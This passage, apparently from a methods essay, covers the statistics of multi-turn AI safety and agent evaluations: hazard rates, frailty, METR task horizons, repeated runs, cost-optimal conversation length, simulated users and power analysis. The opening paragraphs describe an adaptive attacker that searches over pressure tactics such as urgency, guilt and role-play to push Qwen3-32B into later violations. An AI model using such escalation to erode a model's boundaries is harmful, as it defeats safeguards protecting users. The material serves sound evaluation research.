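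The hazard fell even though the simulated user had more help after the first turn. Before each later message, a search program tried up to 20 simulated exchanges using ten kinds of pressure, such as urgency, guilt or role-play. The tested model answered each trial message, the judge scored the answer, and the program used the scores to choose the kind of pressure for the real message. A full conversation could therefore involve up to 280 trial replies that do not appear in the results, so 15 fresh attempts would be far too few for a fair comparison with such an attacker.

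With the search, 44% of Qwen3-32B's initially clean conversations later contained a violation, compared with 13.2% when the simulated user chose its kind of pressure at random. The corresponding constant hazards are 4.1% and 1.0%. The requests, model and judge were the same, so the rate of later violations depends on the user's persistence and skill as well as the model's ability to hold a boundary.

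Wang, Jin and colleagues show that single-turn tests miss many violations. They do not claim that the length of a conversation causes violations, and they say their rates do not apply to ordinary use.

### Why the hazard can fall when no conversation gets safer

A falling hazard does not mean that a model settles down after a difficult start. Take again the example in which half of all conversations are calm, with a 1% risk of failure at every turn, and half are risky, with a 30% risk:

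| Turn | Risky share of conversations still without a failure | Pooled hazard | Failed by the end of this turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 6.8% | 44% |
| 10 | 4% | 2.2% | 53% |

The pooled hazard is the average hazard of the conversations still at risk. At turn 5, it is 0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 1% = 6.8%. As in the earlier example with risks of 2% and 20%, the pooled hazard falls only because the risky conversations tend to end first. Survival analysts use the term "frailty" for an unobserved, lasting difference in risk.

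*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates the effect with people released from prison, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. The decline could mean that individuals gradually reform, but it would also appear if nobody changed and one group had a constant high risk while another had a constant low risk.

The pooled hazard can fall even while the risk within conversations rises. Suppose half of all conversations can never fail, and the hazard in the other half starts at 10% and rises by five points per turn. The pooled hazard climbs from 5% at turn 1 to 9.5% at turn 4, then drops to 6.9% at turn 7, when the hazard in the vulnerable half has reached 40%. Vaupel and Yashin give divorce as a possible example. If some marriages are almost immune and the risk in the rest rises steadily, divorce rates will rise and then fall, although the risk never falls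 within any one marriage.

A rising pooled hazard is more informative than a flat or falling one. If every conversation had a constant hazard, the pooled hazard could stay flat or fall but never rise, however much the conversations differed. An increase too large to be chance therefore means that something changed within conversations, which could be the model, the user or the judge.

### Scripts that escalate

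In many safety tests, the most obvious change during a conversation is in the user's messages. Suppose a model has no memory of earlier turns and fails on 1% of everyday messages, 10% of messages that test a boundary and 30% of open demands. If a script sends three everyday messages, then three boundary tests, then four open demands, the hazard rises from 1% to 10% to 30%. If the user instead drew each message at random from the same mix, the hazard would be 15.3% at every turn.

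Cheng and colleagues' three-phase patient profiles build this kind of increase into the test, and adaptive simulated users can have the same effect. *SaFeR-Steer* attributes the drop in safety over its multi-turn tests to both longer dialogues and progressively stronger attacks, without separating their effects.

Escalation raises the pooled hazard, and the early loss of risky conversations lowers it, so the hazard may stay flat when both occur. Studies that use different scripts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

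Sending the same late message after the real build-up and after harmless small talk of the same length would show whether the earlier turns matter. Both versions should use the conversations that reached, say, turn 8 without a failure, so that they cover the same scenarios.

### The half-life of an AI agent

A similar debate concerns AI agents that carry out long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time.

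Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for every minute of human working time. The success rate then declines exponentially,

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps and that agents must get every one right.

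Human success rates did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply a success rate of 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, at 12 hours, but the observed rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which contradicts its own squaring rule.) People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord noted that mixing people of different ability would also make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer. He added in a footnote that mixing tasks of different difficulty could have the same effect for AI agents.

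In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

in which the hazard is constant if κ = 1 and falls if κ is lower. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent's hazard declines as a task goes on. But a success curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks, so his own footnote offers another explanation for the same estimates.

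### Why one success curve cannot settle it

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the success curve is compatible with both explanations. METR's standard curve has the form

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls with task length. The case β = 1 is easy to check. Suppose every task has its own constant hazard λ, and these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The success rate on tasks of length t is the average of e^(−λt) over that distribution, which is exactly 1/(1 + t/h). The hazard computed from this curve falls with t, although no task has a falling hazard.

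For the general result, Zhao gives each task a frailty Z that multiplies its hazard and writes the probability of success as

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k).

Within a task, the hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Any k of at least β can produce exactly the same success curve, given a suitable distribution of Z. A curve with β = 0.8 can therefore come from falling, constant or rising hazards, and METR could not tell which by adding more tasks. The same holds for the Weibull curve, so the estimate of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53.

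### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once provides the missing information. If two runs are independent once the task is fixed, both succeed with probability

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k)t/s)^k).

This is the probability that one run would succeed on a task of the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over tasks gives Zhao's shift formula:

P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k)t).

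With a constant hazard, the factor is 2. Two runs of a one-hour task then carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. If k = 2, the factor is only 1.4. For a curve with β = 0.8, the three possibilities look the same at the 50% horizon until the evaluator runs each task twice:

| Hazard within a task | k | One run succeeds | Both runs succeed |
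|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rises | 2 | 50% | 43% |

A rising hazard would normally make the success curve steep. If the curve is shallow anyway, tasks must differ greatly in difficulty, so two runs of the same task will usually have the same result.

Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model's 95% interval indicated a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in the older release, the estimates of k ranged from 2.3 to 4.1, and all five intervals indicated a rising hazard.

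The evidence from the newer release is less clear. Nine of its ten most capable models seemed to have rising hazards when the analysis included all tasks, but none did when it included only tasks that people had been timed on. Six models had enough data for a separate analysis of tasks with estimated times, and none of them seemed to have rising hazards there either. The typical estimate of k was also closer to 1 in each of these subsets than in the full data. Combining the two kinds of task may therefore have created part of the apparent rise, though Zhao could not establish the cause.

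All of these results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. If a server fault spoils every run launched together, those runs will agree because of the fault, and the hazard will seem to rise. The older release's result holds when Zhao compares only runs launched at different times, but longer-lasting faults could still affect it. The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, and the choice of which tasks to repeat must not change that mix.

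Even a correct k describes how the hazard changes during a task only if a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so a high k could mean either that errors compound or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need. The evidence is enough to reject Ord's argument that the hazard falls, but not to show that it rises.

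### From tasks to conversation turns

The numbers from this debate do not transfer to conversations. METR's hazard rates are per minute of human work, and its data show only whether a task succeeded in the end. A chatbot's half-life in turns would also depend on what the user says.

The logic of repeated runs does transfer, and it needs fewer assumptions. An evaluator sees every turn, so the first five turns of a ten-turn conversation are an actual five-turn conversation, and the same scenarios supply the early and the late turns. If scenario i has a constant hazard hᵢ, then

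(1 − hᵢ)⁵ × (1 − hᵢ)⁵ = (1 − hᵢ)¹⁰.

The share of scenarios in which two separate runs both survive five turns should therefore equal the share of single runs that survive ten turns. In the example with hazards of 1% and 30%, both shares are 46.6%. If fewer single runs survive ten turns, the hazard rises within scenarios.

This comparison can reveal an increase that the pooled hazard hides. Suppose half of the scenarios are risky, with a hazard of 10% per turn in turns 1 to 5 and 30% per turn in turns 6 to 10, while the other half stay at 1%. The pooled hazard is similar at turn 1 (5.5%) and turn 10 (4.9%). But two runs of the same scenario both survive five turns 62.7% of the time, while a single run survives ten turns only 50.2% of the time.

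Repeated runs of the same scenario can still differ by chance. A careless first reply, for example, may make one run more likely to fail early. As the runs most prone to failure drop out, the hazard within the scenario will seem to fall, even if the risk in each remaining run is unchanged. This is the effect of frailty between runs. Restarting several conversations from the same saved history removes the differences that arose before that point. A rising hazard would still not show whether the model had become more prone to failure or the user had pushed harder.

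Liao and colleagues have already collected data suited to this kind of test, since they ran every setting at one, three, five and seven turns. If each setting has a constant hazard for a given model, the share of settings that are safe in both the one-turn and seven-turn conversations should equal the share that are safe in both the three-turn and five-turn conversations, because each pair contains eight turns. A lower share for the one-turn and seven-turn pair would suggest a rising hazard, provided that the judge first labels every reply separately, so that early violations count equally at all lengths.

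## How many conversations and turns does an evaluation need?

An evaluator with a fixed budget can use it for more conversations, longer ones, repeated runs or more simulated users. Each of these reduces a different part of the error, so the best choice depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate.

### Extra turns cannot replace conversations

The variance of a per-turn rate from k conversations of m turns is σ²/(km) times the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Multiplying this out splits it into two parts:

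Var = σ²ρ/k + σ²(1 − ρ)/(km).

The part σ²ρ/k comes from differences between conversations. It does not contain m, so only more conversations can reduce it. With 100 conversations, an unsafe rate of 5% and ρ = 0.2, the standard error falls quickly at first and then hardly at all:

| Turns per conversation | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error (points) | 2.18 | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 0.99 |

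Adding more turns to each conversation cannot bring it below 0.97. Doubling the number of five-turn conversations to 200 brings it to 0.92, which is better than the result from 100 conversations of 100 turns and takes a tenth as many turns. Medical researchers face the same limit when only a few clinics can join a trial. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* notes that recruiting more patients per clinic then adds only limited precision.

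### The cheapest length

Suppose each conversation costs c to set up, for example to write and check the scenario, and each turn costs s. A budget B then pays for k = B/(c + sm) conversations, and the variance becomes

Var = (σ²/B) × (c + sm) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the length with the smallest variance:

m = √((c/s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

If setting up a conversation costs five times as much as running a turn, the best length is √20, or about 4.5 turns, when ρ = 0.2 and about 9.7 turns when ρ = 0.05.

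A design close to the optimum costs only slightly more. In the example with ρ = 0.2, three-turn conversations cost about 4% more for the same precision, ten-turn conversations 17% more, and twenty-turn conversations 67% more. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a similar example from medicine, where each patient costs 60 and each measurement 10. The formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per patient. A trial with four measurements per patient would cost 8,400 in total, one with three would cost 8,640, and one with a single measurement would cost 12,180.

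### Costs that grow with the history

A model rereads the whole transcript at every turn, so later turns cost more. *EfficientSkill* (2026) notes that the total input grows with the square of the number of turns. Most providers charge less for text that the model has already processed (prefix caching). In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) recalculated the cost of 600 runs by coding agents and found that 98.6% of the input could come from the cache. Ignoring the discount would overstate the cost of these runs about sevenfold.

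If every earlier turn adds 20% of the basic price to the cost of the current one, the best length in the example drops from 4.5 turns to 3.2, and a twenty-turn conversation costs 63 units instead of 25. Caching removes most of this effect. If it cuts the added cost to a tenth, the best length is 4.2 turns and the twenty-turn conversation costs 29 units. The judge and the simulated user also reread the transcript, so the evaluator should check that the caching discount applies to those calls too.

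### Late failures need long conversations

The formula for m assumes that every turn has the same failure rate. If the rate changes during a conversation, conversations of four or five turns estimate only the rate over those turns. In Cheng and colleagues' evaluation, for example, simulated patients were not allowed to make direct high-risk requests in the first six turns, so conversations of the "optimal" length would have ended before any such request.

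The precision of a hazard estimate for late turns depends on how many conversations are still at risk at those turns. If 200 conversations have a hazard of 5% per turn, about 98 reach turn 15 without a failure, and the standard error of the hazard at that turn is 2.2 percentage points. Pooling turns 11 to 15 gives about 540 turns at risk and reduces the standard error to 0.9 percentage points, if the hazard is similar across those turns.

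An evaluator can run only some conversations to full length, for example by randomly choosing a quarter of them in advance to run for 15 turns and stopping the rest after five. Because the choice is random, the early stops are non-informative censoring, so a survival analysis can combine both groups.

Showing that failures are rare requires many conversations, however long each one is. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of conversations contain a failure, an evaluator needs 299 independent conversations without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

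### New scenarios, repeated runs or branches

Suppose the scenario accounts for 15% of the variance of a turn's label, the individual run for 5%, and the single turn for the remaining 80%. An evaluator wants the unsafe rate over turns 6 to 10, which is 5%, and can afford 400 endings of conversations:

| Design | Turns generated | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 scenarios, one run each | 4,000 | 0.65 |
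| 100 scenarios, four separate runs each | 4,000 | 0.98 |
| 100 scenarios, one shared history each, four branches after turn 5 | 2,500 | 1.07 |
| 20 scenarios, 20 separate runs each | 4,000 | 1.95 |

Adding new scenarios improves precision the most if they are easy to write. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves more generally that distinct items always estimate a model's average more precisely than repeated ones. The scenarios should also cover different kinds of situation. Hardy and colleagues estimated that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

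Repeated runs help less when a model's results are more consistent. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Results may vary more between runs in conversations. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents on simulated phone calls. The median gap between the share of scenarios an agent passed at least once and its score for passing every time was 44 percentage points.

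Repeated runs help much more if the conclusion covers only the scenarios in the test. Differences between scenarios then add no error, and the standard error is 0.50 points for all three designs with separate runs. This explains why advice on repetition conflicts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recommend several runs per task because scores on one fixed benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found that pooling all runs as if they were independent gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems.

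An evaluator also needs repeated runs to find out which scenarios go badly. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a model's overall pass rate had a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points across three repeats, but results on individual chat tasks agreed only moderately between repeats (a kappa of about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Branches save money because the early turns are generated only once, but they share whatever happened in those turns. The table assumes the worst case, in which the shared history determines everything that distinguishes one run from another. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) compared branches with full reruns on customer-service tasks. With 12 runs per task, full reruns found 13.6 failures per 100,000 tokens and exposed failures in 78 different tasks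 on average. Replacing four of the reruns with branches raised the number of failures per 100,000 tokens to 15.1 but reduced the number of tasks with failures to 75. Adding user messages designed to differ from the original ones raised both figures, to 16.2 and 81.

That method is good for finding failures but cannot estimate how often they occur, because a language model picked the branching points where a change would have the largest effect. For a fair estimate, the evaluator should branch at a fixed turn, from a random sample of the conversations that reached it, and cluster by scenario.

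### How much do simulated users matter?

If results differ between simulated users with variance τ², averaging over u of them leaves an error variance of τ²/u, which neither scenarios nor turns can reduce. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a GPT-4o agent on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and changed only the model that played the customer:

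| Simulated user | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

After subtracting the noise between runs, the standard deviation between simulated users is about 4 points. The standard error for a conclusion about simulated users in general is therefore at least 4 points if the evaluation uses one simulated user, and at least 2 points if it uses four. This estimate is rough because it comes from only four models. Differences between simulated users can also be much larger, as in the companion tests by Liao and colleagues.

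Averaging over simulated users doesn't remove errors that they all share. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time, because they gave more information at once and complained less. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation gave lower success rates than people did, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

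Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people and found errors in both directions. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Part of this pattern is probably regression to the mean. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of five failures in a row, so new simulated runs of the tasks with no successes would also have produced some. A fresh set of simulated runs would separate this effect from a real difference between people and simulated users.

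Results also vary between groups of real users. The agent's success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. An evaluation with real users should therefore describe who they were, just as one with simulated users should name the model that simulated them.

A simulated user that favours one model can reverse a comparison between models, while one that is equally easy on every model does little harm. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instructed simulated users to excuse one agent's errors, which changed the agents' scores and ranks. Three published methods for checking simulated users failed to detect this bias, but a new set of checks in the paper did. None of the six simulated users they tested was best on all three of their criteria.

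Discarding bad simulations can also bias the results. Bogavelli and colleagues regenerated 12.0% of conversations because the simulated user had made an error, almost always by straying from its instructions. If a strange reply by the agent makes such errors more likely, regeneration removes some of the agent's worst conversations. Reporting the regeneration rate for each agent would reveal any large differences between agents.

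Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. That set still has to be fairly large, because estimating the gap between people and simulated users to within 10 percentage points takes about 150 independent conversations of each kind when success rates are near 64% and 78%. Somewhat fewer are needed if both use the same tasks.

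### A power calculation by simulation

Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size. Suppose an evaluator expects model B to have half the unsafe rate of model A, 3% of turns instead of 6%, and plans one five-turn conversation per model in each scenario. The evaluator can simulate the study as follows:

1. Give each scenario a risk per turn for model A, 22% in one scenario out of five (chosen at random) and 2% in the others.
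2. Set model B's risk to 20% of A's in a random half of the scenarios and to 80% in the other half, so that the improvement varies.
3. Multiply the risk in each conversation by 0.5 or 1.5 at random, to represent chance events that affect the whole conversation.
4. Draw five safe or unsafe labels for each conversation.
5. In each scenario, subtract B's share of unsafe turns from A's, and apply a t-test to these differences.
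6. Repeat all the steps 2,000 times and count how often the p-value is below 0.05.

The power is about 35% with 60 scenarios, 55% with 100, 80% with 180 and 95% with 300. The simulation's standard error is about one percentage point with 2,000 repetitions.

For a simple comparison of averages, a formula from Miller provides a check. The number of scenarios needed for 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/R + σ_B²/R)/δ².

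Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance of the true difference across scenarios, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between runs of the same scenario, and R is the number of runs per model. The simulated study has δ = 0.03, ω² = 0.0025, σ_A² = 0.012 and σ_B² = 0.006, so with one run per model it needs 179 scenarios. With two runs per model it needs about 100, and with four about 60. The number of conversations per model rises from about 180 to 200 and 240, so repeating runs is worthwhile if scenarios are hard to write. If each model had its own scenarios, with one run each, the study would need about 235 scenarios per model.

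These results depend on the assumed risks, which should come from a pilot study with at least two runs per scenario. Halving the difference between the models would roughly quadruple the number of scenarios needed. The simulation also assumes that the risk stays constant over the five turns, that labels are independent once the conversation's risk is fixed, that the judge makes no errors, and that the simulated user behaves the same way with both models. The evaluator can relax any of these assumptions by changing a step of the simulation, such as by flipping 2% of the safe labels to imitate a judge's false alarms.

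Simulation is most useful when no formula for power exists. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) explains that mixed-effects models have no such formula and shows how to simulate from a model fitted to earlier data. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* does the same with the R package simr for experiments in which every participant sees every item, much as every model is run on every scenario here. For a survival analysis, the evaluator would generate labels up to the first failure and replace the t-test with the planned regression.

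### Choosing a design and a method

| Quantity of interest | Design | Analysis | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate per turn | many scenarios, one conversation each | average with standard errors clustered by scenario | numbers of turns, conversations and scenarios; ρ; interval |
| Share of conversations with a failure | many scenarios, fixed length | proportion with a Wilson interval | length, number of failed conversations, interval |
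| Timing of the first failure | long conversations, with users who stay to the limit | life table or discrete-time logistic regression | number at risk and hazard at each turn, censoring, restricted mean |
| Difference between two models | same scenarios and simulated users for both | paired differences, or a mixed model in which the gap varies by scenario | difference, interval, variation across scenarios |
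| Worst scenarios | several runs per scenario | mixed model with partial pooling | runs and pooled estimate for each scenario |
| Which type of reply follows which | whole conversations with every turn labelled | transition table for each speaker, with a cluster bootstrap | counts, baseline from the same conversations, judge's error rates |
| Effect of one failure on the next | continuations from the same history after a failure and after a safe reply | differences within histories, clustered by scenario | both failure rates, number of histories, histories without a safe reply |
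| Whether risk rises within scenarios | at least two long runs per scenario | survival of two short runs compared with one long run | both survival rates, interval for the difference |
| Performance with real users | several simulated users, plus people on some of the same scenarios | separate estimates for each simulated user and for people | range across simulated users, gap to people, description of the people |
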